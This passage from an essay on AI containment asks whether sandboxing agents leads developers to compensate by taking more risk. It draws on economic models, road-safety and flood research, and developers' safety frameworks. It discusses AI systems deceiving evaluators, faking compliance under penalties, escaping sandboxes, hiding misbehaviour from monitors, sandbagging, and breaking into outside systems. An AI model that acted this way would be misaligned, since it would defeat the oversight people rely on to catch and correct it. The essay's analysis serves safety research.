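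Guest and colleagues wrote about alignment research, but the valley exists for any measure that makes a developer more willing to deploy. They add that it can appear before release, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training a dangerous model. Their remedies include licences for risky models and limits on who can obtain the computing power needed to build them. In Trammell's terms, a licence that capped C at 1 would raise the chance of survival at S = 4 from 0.47 to 0.78.

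So far the lab has known the true risk. If it always believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and S = 2, C rises from 1 to 3 and the chance of survival falls from 0.61 to 0.22. Guest and colleagues call this kind of error the "false sense of security" problem and describe several ways alignment work could cause it.

The people deciding whether to deploy a system may misjudge it. In one experiment, a robot trained to grasp objects instead learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which fooled the human evaluators. A developer may also do safety work mainly for show. Or a technique may work well on current systems, leading people to relax just before it fails on later ones.

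Their example of the last problem is Sydney, the blatantly misaligned chatbot that Microsoft built into its search engine, Bing, in 2023. Microsoft could apparently have improved Sydney's behaviour with existing training methods. Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because the episode made more people aware of the alignment problem without doing much harm, and those methods might not have worked on more capable systems.

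The same could happen with a sandbox that holds today's agents but not more capable ones. To reduce the danger, Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits, clear statements about whether a technique will work on more capable AI, and keeping the ability to change or withdraw a system after deployment. For containment, the statements would probably help most, because the company's managers can see that the sandbox has held but can't tell from its record how capable an agent would have to be to get out.

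### The climber who is certain to fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, go further and argue that, under certain assumptions, people should not make AI safer. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would improve her grip and let her climb higher, but it wouldn't prevent the fall. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, but a fall from much higher would kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

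The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

By "failure" the three philosophers mean something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They present the argument as a puzzle in which anyone who rejects the conclusion must choose which premise to give up. The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't help them become more dangerous.

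Optimists argue that failure is not certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues, who treat this as one family of replies, answer that all safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety becomes increasingly hard to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. Powerful AI could also help with safety, but if its abilities to protect and to harm stay evenly matched, harm will eventually prevail by chance, and the longer that takes, the more powerful the AI will be.

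Mitigators accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage. The philosophers do not object to ordinary mitigation, but they doubt it can keep up with very powerful AI. They also warn that mitigation could spread failures out over time, making both early and late ones more common. If harm grows with the square of the time before failure, a certain failure in year 10 causes 100 units of harm, while equal chances of failure in year 5 and year 15 cause an average of 125.

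Holists argue against judging safety measures by the first failure. People might learn more from a bad failure than from a mild one, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm. Or a final catastrophe may be coming anyway, in which case people should prevent what suffering they can in the meantime. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. They find the proposed benefits too speculative and don't accept that a final catastrophe is certain. They admit they have no decisive answer to the view that a severe first failure would end all climbing permanently.

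Containment most plausibly satisfies the third of the four premises. A sandbox stops weak agents from causing small disasters and probably fails only when an agent is strong enough to defeat it, so the first serious failure comes later and involves a more powerful system. The second premise requires that failure to be worse as well, which depends on the sandbox's design. The philosophers list containment under mitigation, and they accept that it could be a great idea to fix handles to the rock, which make the climb safer and also let a falling climber slow herself. A sandbox that confines an escaped agent to one small network is like the handles, while one that fails completely is closer to the chalk.

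The premise of certain failure is much weaker. If the chance of failure stayed at 1% a year forever, failure would eventually be certain, although the chance over a century would be only 63%. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total chance would never reach 2%. The philosophers' replies to the optimists are good reasons to doubt that safety will improve that quickly, but they don't prove that failure is certain.

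The comparison with the climber also implicitly assumes that a small accident prevents a larger one. A climber who falls from four feet is back on the ground, but an AI accident that kills 10,000 people doesn't return AI to an earlier stage, and developers could go on to build the system that causes the greater catastrophe. Suppose that one such accident is certain without containment and won't happen with it, and that a later catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. Containment then increases expected deaths only if it raises the chance of the later catastrophe by more than 1 in 800,000.

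That is a tiny margin, so the case for letting the accident happen depends almost entirely on whether it would make the catastrophe less likely. It might, if people responded by slowing down or taking alignment more seriously. But Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people can apply the lessons of failures quickly enough to keep up with AI. The more justified that doubt is, the less anyone gains by letting small failures happen. Their argument therefore gives little reason to avoid containment unless small failures are unusually likely to change what developers do.

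### Competition between developers

The lab in Trammell's model has no competitors. Robert Trager and colleagues developed the safety-performance tradeoff model to study companies that compete. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version with Trager, describes a case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, but see no fall in risk a few years later.

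In the model, a company can accept more risk in return for a more capable system, which earns it more if no disaster occurs. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer. Each company could keep its performance the same and be safer, or it could use the breakthrough to raise performance and beat its rivals. Competition can lead companies to take enough extra risk to cancel the whole safety gain, an effect called risk compensation.

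The exception is a company that is already at its "performance boundary", where any further improvement would be prohibitively expensive. It can't use the breakthrough to become more competitive, so the risk falls. As in Trammell's model, safety work does the most good when companies are already being reckless. For more careful companies, small breakthroughs may achieve nothing until together they push everyone to the boundary. A safety technique that doesn't scale with performance also reduces risk, and containment may be such a technique.

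Modeling Cooperation considers an overall increase in risk possible in the model but highly unlikely in practice. Such an increase occurs more readily in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) that models two rival states. Each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. In one example, losing the race is 30% as bad as a shared disaster. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states always deploy it. Just above 17%, the state that is behind is willing to hold back, and the overall risk is lower than just below it.

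A small safety improvement that lowers the figure from just above 17% to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely. The two models probably differ on this because the states choose between a few distinct versions, so a slight change can lead them to choose a much riskier one. Hostility never lowers the overall risk, but it makes a safety improvement more likely to help, because bitter rivals are already using their most dangerous technology. The draft also reports that a capable state that has fallen behind can be especially reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same pattern among human players.

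The more recent *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points in the same direction. It models two firms that share a risk of disaster and finds that they can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Containment that lowered the risk could therefore prolong a race that the firms would otherwise have stopped out of fear.

The effect also depends on which developer receives the help. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines subsidies for AI developers and finds that supporting a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, while supporting one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. Subsidies differ from safety techniques, but Modeling Cooperation likewise notes that improving only the leader's safety can reduce risk. A developer with an unusually good sandbox might therefore do more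 good by staying ahead than by sharing the sandbox, though none of these models shows that it would use its lead to work on alignment.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

The models so far all concern compensation, whereas *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how one company's safety work can crowd out another's. A general-purpose developer builds an AI model and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can add more safety. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product, and each pays for its own contribution to safety. Each company's cost grows with the square of its contribution, so sharing the work costs less than having one company do it all.

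In the simplest example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50 with no regulation. If the companies split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist, but not the general-purpose developer, to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. This rule can lower safety even though the product already exceeds the minimum, because the developer now knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall to stay in business. The developer can cut its own contribution to zero, and the specialist will raise the product to 0.49 and no further.

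Overall safety falls only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49, but the developer now contributes nothing to it. With the same equal split, the developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25, while the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule has this perverse effect whenever the two companies share revenue, as long as costs follow the same pattern and the companies choose only safety. Simulations in which the companies also chose a level of performance gave similar results.

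A rule requiring companies that use AI agents to keep them in sandboxes could work in much the same way. The company that trained the agent would know that every customer had to contain it, and might spend less on alignment. The comparison is not exact, because the formal model treats safety as a single quantity and lets one company's contribution fully replace the other's. A customer's sandbox can't fully replace alignment if, for example, the agent's reports are misleading. But a developer under commercial pressure might treat it as a replacement anyway.

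The remedy is to regulate both companies. In the same example, Laufer and colleagues require the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1. Safety doubles and both companies' profits rise from 0.19 to 0.25, because each can now rely on the other to do its share. For AI agents, this would mean requiring the developer to provide evidence about the agent's dispositions and the customer to contain the agent.

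### When penalties favour the appearance of alignment

A developer can also use its control over AI systems to select the better ones, by refusing to deploy or fund those that behave badly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), published in November, models how this selection changes a population of AI systems over time. The kinds of system that developers copy most become common, whether or not the systems want to reproduce.

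There are four types of system. Self-directed systems use their resources only for themselves. Compliant systems help people, which slows their spread by 10%. Display systems are self-directed but look compliant to evaluators, and keeping up the appearance slows their spread by 15%. Escape systems spread through channels that people don't control, which slows their spread by 20%. Evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant systems 10% of the time. As a penalty, any system they judge self-directed loses a share of its copies.

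The table shows how fast each type grows, relative to a system with no costs or penalties. In the formulas, p is the penalty.

| Type | Growth | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 1 − 0.9p | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.9 × (1 − 0.1p) | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.85 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

When the penalty is weak, self-directed systems do best because being caught does them little harm. Compliant systems do best only when the penalty is moderate, between about 0.12 and 0.56. When it is severe, the display type does best, because compliant systems lose so much when evaluators misjudge them that being good at passing the evaluation works better than complying.

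The upper limit depends heavily on what Lo and Zhao assume about oversight. In their model, display systems always fool the evaluators, while honest systems fail one time in ten. Compliance would beat the alternatives even at the maximum penalty if evaluators made mistakes only 5% of the time, or if faking compliance cost 20% instead of 15%. But if faking cost less than complying, no penalty would work. The model therefore supports accurate evaluation more strongly than it supports mild penalties. Lo and Zhao treat their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

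This effect differs from risk compensation and crowding out because the developer may be trying hard to align its systems and still end up with ones that only look aligned. This could happen to a company that retires every agent its monitors catch misbehaving. The remaining agents will include well-behaved ones and ones the monitors can't catch, and the company may not be able to tell them apart.

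In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider whether people would keep the ability to exercise control. Staying able to manage without AI is a disadvantage except when AI fails, so fewer people do it as failures become rarer. If failures happen in 15% of generations and independence reduces a person's reproductive success by 30%, selection favours a population that is half independent. If failures fall to 3%, the independent share falls to a tenth. If a fully independent population could impose a penalty of 0.5, the penalty people can actually impose falls from 0.25, at which compliant systems prevail, to 0.05, at which self-directed systems prevail.

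Lo and Zhao's process depends on some people having more children than others, so it would take human generations and is unlikely to matter on the timescale of AI development. Organisations can lose skills much faster. If a company's containment prevents nearly every incident, its managers may well decide they no longer need people who can check an agent's work without help from another AI.

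## Risk compensation measured in people

Trammell assumed that his lab would trade risk against benefit. Economists have tested whether people do the same, mostly by studying drivers. Compensation is partial if riskier behaviour cancels some of a safety gain, and full if it cancels all of it. Suppose a device cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 20%. If drivers become careless enough to crash 25% more often, compensation is full, because as many of them die as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

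### Car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit new safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many lives the rules had saved. Engineering studies implied that 20% more people would have died on the roads without the devices. Peltzman compared trends in road deaths with economic and other data, and concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths at all. His figures suggested that the rules had saved some people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers had responded to the extra protection by driving faster or less carefully.

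Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data. Stronger evidence against Peltzman came from *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), which used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. After allowing for the type and age of the vehicle, it found substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile in cars built to federal standards. These cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman had predicted that safer cars would lead drivers to take more risks and kill more of these people. The study linked the standards to about 37,000 fewer deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, used trends over time, as Peltzman had,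 and did find some compensation, but the direct benefits of the devices far outweighed it.

Seat belt laws allow a cleaner test, because US states introduced them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) covers 1983 to 1997. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5.9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles, compared with 4% fewer for laws that required police to have another reason for the stop. If belted drivers were taking more risks, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but Cohen and Einav found no significant increase in those deaths.

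Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, added 22 years of data and newer statistical methods. They put the benefit of the stricter laws at 5% to 9% and again found little evidence of harm to people outside the car. They don't rule out modest compensation, because a few versions of their analysis, including some that gave populous states more weight, showed more deaths outside the car.

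These benefits are much smaller than the protection a belt gives in a crash. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, report that belts cut deaths by 40% to 60% in studies based on crash tests or accident reports, but by about 10% in studies of whole populations. They attribute the gap to risk compensation and to careful drivers being more likely to wear belts. The two kinds of study also measure somewhat different things, since a seat-belt law affects only people who weren't already wearing belts.

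Maheshri and Winston point out that belt use in the United States rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk by 45%, that rise alone should have reduced deaths in cars by about 14%. But Americans also drove more miles and acquired smartphones over the same period, so nobody can tell from this comparison how much of the shortfall came from drivers taking more risks because they wore belts.

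A sandbox test has the same limitation as a crash test. It can measure how well the sandbox contains an agent doing a particular task, but it can't show which tasks the company will give agents once it trusts the sandbox.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed individual drivers instead of whole states. They surveyed 1,307 people in Washington State and matched the answers to official accident records for 1992 to 1996. In that time, 271 drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get these devices, but neither had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues suggest that drivers traded the extra safety for faster trips.

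That would be full compensation, but the evidence is weak. The researchers couldn't observe speed, and only 16 accidents in their sample caused an evident injury or worse, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. Airbags also don't prevent collisions, so one would expect an unchanged collision rate if people with airbags drove as they had before.

### Motor racing

Risk compensation is hard to measure on ordinary roads because weather, traffic and drivers vary so much. NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation, offers better conditions. Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007) that he and Todd Nesbit could observe the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer.

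Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong support for risk compensation among NASCAR drivers. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving in races between 1972 and 1993. Five drivers with long careers, whom Sobel and Nesbit examined separately, also had more accidents as their cars became safer. If accidents rise by 2% and each is 10% less likely to injure someone, injuries fall by about 8%, so the extra accidents cancel roughly a fifth of the benefit.

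A later study by Andrew Maness, covering 662 races from 1994 to 2013, found a larger response. The economics blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014) reports that a 10% improvement in safety increased recklessness by up to 3.8%. By the same arithmetic, drivers' recklessness offset up to about a third of the benefit. The combination of a head-and-neck restraint, energy-absorbing track walls and a redesigned car increased the number of wrecked vehicles by 3.6%.

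Some of the risk fell on people the new equipment didn't protect. In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) studied one major NASCAR safety rule and found more accidents on the track and greater danger to spectators and pit crews.

Formula One is a case of full compensation. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The estimated response was stronger when the analysis considered only drivers' chance of dying once an accident had happened. This is worrying for containment, which also leaves an agent's misbehaviour possible but makes it less harmful. However, Trammell's model predicts the most compensation when people are holding back a great deal, as drivers may have been because racing was so deadly in those years.

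People also become more careful when something seems more dangerous, though this may not last. Building Speed describes Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Car insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal, and within two years road deaths were back at their old level. The article also notes that no one had died in NASCAR's top three series since 2001, and that by 2015 only eight full-time drivers in a field of more than 40 had raced when drivers were still being killed. It didn't test whether the newcomers took more risks, but they had much less experience of what a fatal crash does to the sport.

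### Building behind levees

A levee, an embankment that keeps a river off nearby land, stops small floods but not the largest. When the land stays dry for years, people can start building on it, and a flood that gets past the levee then destroys far more than it would have before. Geographers call this the "levee effect". The American geographer Gilbert White warned in the 1940s that flood defences encouraged building on flood plains. Jan Kulveit's argument about AI warning shots uses a similar comparison with a dam.

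The effect on average losses can be very different from the effect on the worst loss. Suppose that a river floods 100 houses every ten years, an average of ten a year. A levee then stops every flood except one that comes every 200 years. If the settlement grows to 1,000 houses, the average loss falls to five a year, but the rare flood now ruins ten times as many houses as any flood did before. If it grows to 3,000, the average loss rises to 15 a year, and compensation is more than full. (These numbers are invented.)

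Some of the best field evidence comes from the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where neighbouring areas have had different levels of flood protection since the 1960s. Ruknul Ferdous and colleagues reported in 2020 that population density had grown more where protection was better. When the river flooded in 2017, death rates were lower in the less protected areas. One flood in a few places isn't enough to tell how common this pattern is, and the areas may have differed in other ways. But the result fits the idea that people who are used to small floods prepare for large ones.

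The levee effect is a closer parallel to containment than a seat belt is. By the time an agent is capable enough to get past the sandbox, the company may depend on agents throughout its business. The damage would then depend on both how often the sandbox failed and how much the company had built in reliance on it. The company might still be better off on average, as the settlement of 1,000 houses is.

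### Learning about climate engineering

Studies of seat belts and levees can show whether people take more risks, but not whether they lose interest in a more fundamental remedy. Researchers on climate engineering have come closer to testing the second effect. Climate engineering means deliberately intervening in the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere or removing carbon dioxide from the air. Critics have long worried that the prospect of such a stopgap would weaken support for cutting emissions.

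For *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Christine Merk and colleagues gave more than 650 people a chance to spend money on reducing emissions, after telling some of them about spraying particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Those who had heard about the spraying did more to reduce emissions than those who hadn't, which is the opposite of risk compensation. The data suggested that the idea had frightened them.

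Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found some evidence of risk compensation in a 2017 survey of nearly 1,000 American adults about carbon dioxide removal. Reading about certain kinds of removal made climate change seem less threatening, which reduced support for policies to cut emissions. This pattern was stronger among conservatives. In some cases, other effects of the information partly offset the drop in support. Reading about reforestation did not reduce support in this way.

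The difference probably lies in whether the stopgap alarms people or reassures them, and containment could do either. A company that tells its board it must guard against its own agent trying to escape may make the board keener on alignment. A company that says only that its agents run in a secure environment may make the board less keen. However, these experiments measured the immediate reactions of individuals, most of whom would not have decided how to spend a research budget.

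### An experiment on an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) reports an experiment that varied the danger directly. Participants were paired online, and each acted as a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round, and the player in front won a prize worth £2.

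A winner who had made unsafe choices could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The last column of the table shows the risk for a winner who chose unsafe development as often as the group did on average.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Risk of a setback |
|---|---|---|---|
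| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6.4% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 50.8% |

Players were somewhat bolder when the danger was low, but not nearly enough to cancel the difference in danger. If the 10% group had played like the 90% group, its risk would have been 5.6% instead of 6.4%. The rules made full compensation impossible, because even a player in the 10% group who always chose unsafe development faced a risk of only 10%.

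Even this small response is uncertain. The experimenters originally planned to compare only the 60% and 90% groups, which behaved almost identically. They added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. Unsafe choices were significantly more common in the 10% group in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

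The other player's behaviour was a better predictor. People were much more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. They also seemed to take more risks when they fell behind, but this result came only from an exploratory analysis. The effect was clearest when both players had just chosen safely, and it was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that companies become reckless when they fall behind. But if companies copy each other's risks, one company's decision to give a contained agent more freedom could lead its competitors to do the same.

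### How far this applies to AI developers

Compensation was partial in most of the measured cases. Claims of full compensation come from Peltzman's disputed analysis, a sample of Washington drivers with very few serious injuries, and an unusually deadly period of Formula One. The flood evidence is the best reason to think that protection can make the worst outcome more severe, even if it reduces losses on average.

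AI developers are more like racing drivers than ordinary motorists because there are few of them, they compete hard, and moving faster can bring large rewards. The NASCAR results are therefore probably a better guide than the seat-belt laws, and this suggests that developers will compensate to some degree. But a handful of companies could easily behave differently from the average driver in any group, and one unusually bold company might create most of the danger.

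Racing drivers also risk their own lives, while most of the harm from an AI system could fall on people outside the company. A developer that cares little about those people has less caution to give up when its containment improves. Any extra risk it does take falls mainly on them, as it did on the spectators and pit crews at NASCAR races. A developer that worries about lawsuits or losing customers may give up more caution, because good containment makes both less likely.

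The hazard also differs because a scheming agent, unlike a track wall or a river, might look for weaknesses in the precautions against it, and an agent that only wants to finish its task could find a gap by accident. In the earlier example, the sandbox cuts the chance of harm per task to a tenth. If the company responds by assigning twice as many tasks, the total risk still falls by 80%. But if the company also switches to a more capable agent, and the same sandbox only halves that agent's chance of causing harm, the total risk returns to its original level, even if the new agent would be no more dangerous without a sandbox than the old one.

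## What developers' safety documents rely on

A developer with a better sandbox doesn't have to give its agents more freedom, and its own rules could forbid it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published documents about when a powerful model is safe enough to use. If other safeguards are strong enough, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules let them use a model without establishing how it is disposed to behave. Anthropic's argument instead depends heavily on its models' inability to hide misbehaviour.

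### OpenAI's five claims

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers very large harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI. When a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in one of these areas, the company must have suitable safeguards before deploying it.

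OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and for a misaligned model that causes harm on its own. It lists five claims that could show the risk from a misaligned model is low enough.

| Claim | What OpenAI would have to show | What the claim concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model can't carry out the harmful task alone | Ability |
| Value alignment | The model avoids harm in new situations and shows very little deception or scheming | Disposition |
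| Instruction alignment | The model follows instructions, even vague ones, and they rule out severe harm | Disposition |
| System oversight | People and AI monitors detect and stop harmful actions | Monitoring |
| System architecture | The model lacks the access it would need to do harm | Containment |

OpenAI asks for one or more of these claims to cover every plausible route to severe harm that it knows about. One claim is enough, so containment and alignment can substitute for each other. The company with the coding agent could meet this standard with a good sandbox, without ever asking what the agent would do outside it. It could also do without the sandbox if the agent had reliably good values. OpenAI calls the list illustrative, so it may demand more in a particular case.

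OpenAI doesn't rank the five claims, but some are easier to support than others. OpenAI suggests testing its monitoring by training an agent to be as hostile as the testers like and checking whether the monitors catch it. It suggests testing its containment by seeing whether a model can get past deliberately weakened versions of the controls. For value alignment, it suggests looking for harmful behaviour, but finding none is weaker evidence because a scheming model may behave well under test. A team in a hurry would probably argue from monitoring or containment. Developers can no longer make the claim about autonomy once a model can work alone for long periods.

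The choice of claim also affects how OpenAI interprets a blocked escape attempt. OpenAI counts an attempt to escape a container as evidence against instruction alignment. If the company is relying on the container instead, the same attempt may be evidence that the container works. The attempt still matters to OpenAI in that case, because a model that tends to undermine its safeguards may need safeguards strong enough to withstand it. But the company can meet that requirement by strengthening the container without changing the model.

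OpenAI's rules on misalignment are weakest at the High level of AI self-improvement, where the two-stage model in Wentworth's debate with his critics suggests they matter most. A model with High cybersecurity ability needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. A model reaches High in AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would, but that level alone requires only security controls. OpenAI may ask for a report on misalignment safeguards if such a model can also carry out long, harmful plans without direction. At the next level, Critical, the rules require OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

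*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from AI Lab Watch, called the new framework clearly better than its predecessor but "totally inadequate", especially on misalignment. One complaint was that OpenAI doesn't say how confident it must be that a safeguard works. This matters when containment substitutes for alignment, because the people who want to use the model then judge whether a sandbox is good enough to make up for not knowing the model's dispositions. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership decides and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

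The framework was still the foundation of OpenAI's approach in May 2026, according to the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). By August, OpenAI was planning to revise it. The company's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, and there were early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, partly to allow time to gather that evidence.

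OpenAI now describes monitoring, alignment and security as safeguards that reinforce each other, whereas its 2025 framework lets it choose among them. If the revision requires evidence of alignment, OpenAI will no longer be able to rely on a good sandbox alone.

### Google DeepMind's alternatives

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold specifically for misalignment. A model reaches it if it understands its own situation and evades basic oversight so well that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out that the model will significantly undermine human control. The September 2025 version had no explicit criteria for accepting this risk, but the April 2026 version allows the company to use the model if the company's safeguards have made the risk acceptable, or if the model is very unlikely to have the "propensities" (dispositions) that would make it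 dangerous.

Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, can accept a model without establishing that its dispositions are good. But its safeguards include alignment training as well as monitoring and limits on access, and it considers what it knows about the model's dispositions when judging whether the safeguards are sufficient.

The rules become stricter for models that substantially accelerate AI research, or that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. The company can no longer rely on confidence in such a model's dispositions as an alternative to safeguards. It must judge that its safeguards are sufficient and support that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. This is sensible if the company doubts its own ability to judge dispositions, but it relies most on safeguards when models are most capable,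 which is when advocates of control expect containment to become less reliable.

Google DeepMind also requires stronger safeguards when the evidence suggests that misalignment is likely, and allows weaker ones when it suggests that misalignment is unlikely. This gives the company a reason to study its models' dispositions even when its containment is good, because reassuring findings could save it money. It also lets the company relax its containment if alignment improves.

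The alternatives apply to external deployment and to "high-risk" internal deployment, meaning some uses of the model inside the company. They do not apply to further development, so the company may keep training a model that meets neither. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered the update an improvement overall, but criticised its reliance on the company's own judgment and the lack of outside accountability.

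### Anthropic's argument from what its models can't hide

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains a much more detailed argument about misalignment. It covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic considered eight ways a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code to help a later model, or copying itself to outside computers.

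The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the document, that the document excludes honest mistakes. It therefore mostly excludes Wentworth's typical disaster, in which an AI produces a convincing but wrong solution to alignment. Anthropic does consider a model that holds back effort on safety research, but an AI that tried its best and failed would not count as misaligned.

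The central claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without anyone noticing. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing the right moments to misbehave. Anthropic uses these findings about ability to draw conclusions about the models' dispositions. A severely misaligned model would sometimes misbehave, and if it couldn't hide this, it would get caught. Anthropic hasn't caught its models doing anything that severe, so it concludes they probably aren't severely misaligned.

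The strength of this reasoning depends on how likely the company would be to notice. Suppose that it starts with a 10% chance that its model is severely misaligned. If the model is bad at hiding, the company would miss the misalignment only 5% of the time, so finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If the model is good at hiding and the company would miss it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 9%. (These numbers are invented. Anthropic gives ratings in words.)

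Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. Some it already knows about. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, which means that it affects the model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, which means that it appears only in particular ones. For each kind, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = probability of misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented.

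| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive and severe | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent and severe | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

Anthropic doesn't claim that its models are fully aligned. It considers some misalignment highly probable because it has seen examples, but it thinks these come from models trying too hard to complete their tasks and wouldn't lead to a catastrophe.

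The ratings for unknown misalignment depend much more on the claim about covert capabilities. Anthropic has seen no severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier models trained in similar ways, but this is reassuring only if it would have noticed. It makes a similar argument about context-dependent misalignment, but the argument is weaker there because a problem that appears rarely is easier to miss. Anthropic adds that current models probably aren't capable enough to carry out all the steps a catastrophe would require.

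The argument that Anthropic would prevent the harm also depends on models being unable to hide well. Anthropic expects that a model would have to make several harmful attempts, that many of these would be monitored, and that the monitors would notice at least one, leading staff to stop the model. A model with strong covert capabilities could defeat the monitors, and the argument would then fail. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would also fail if its models had such capabilities, and it worries that it may have misjudged those capabilities.

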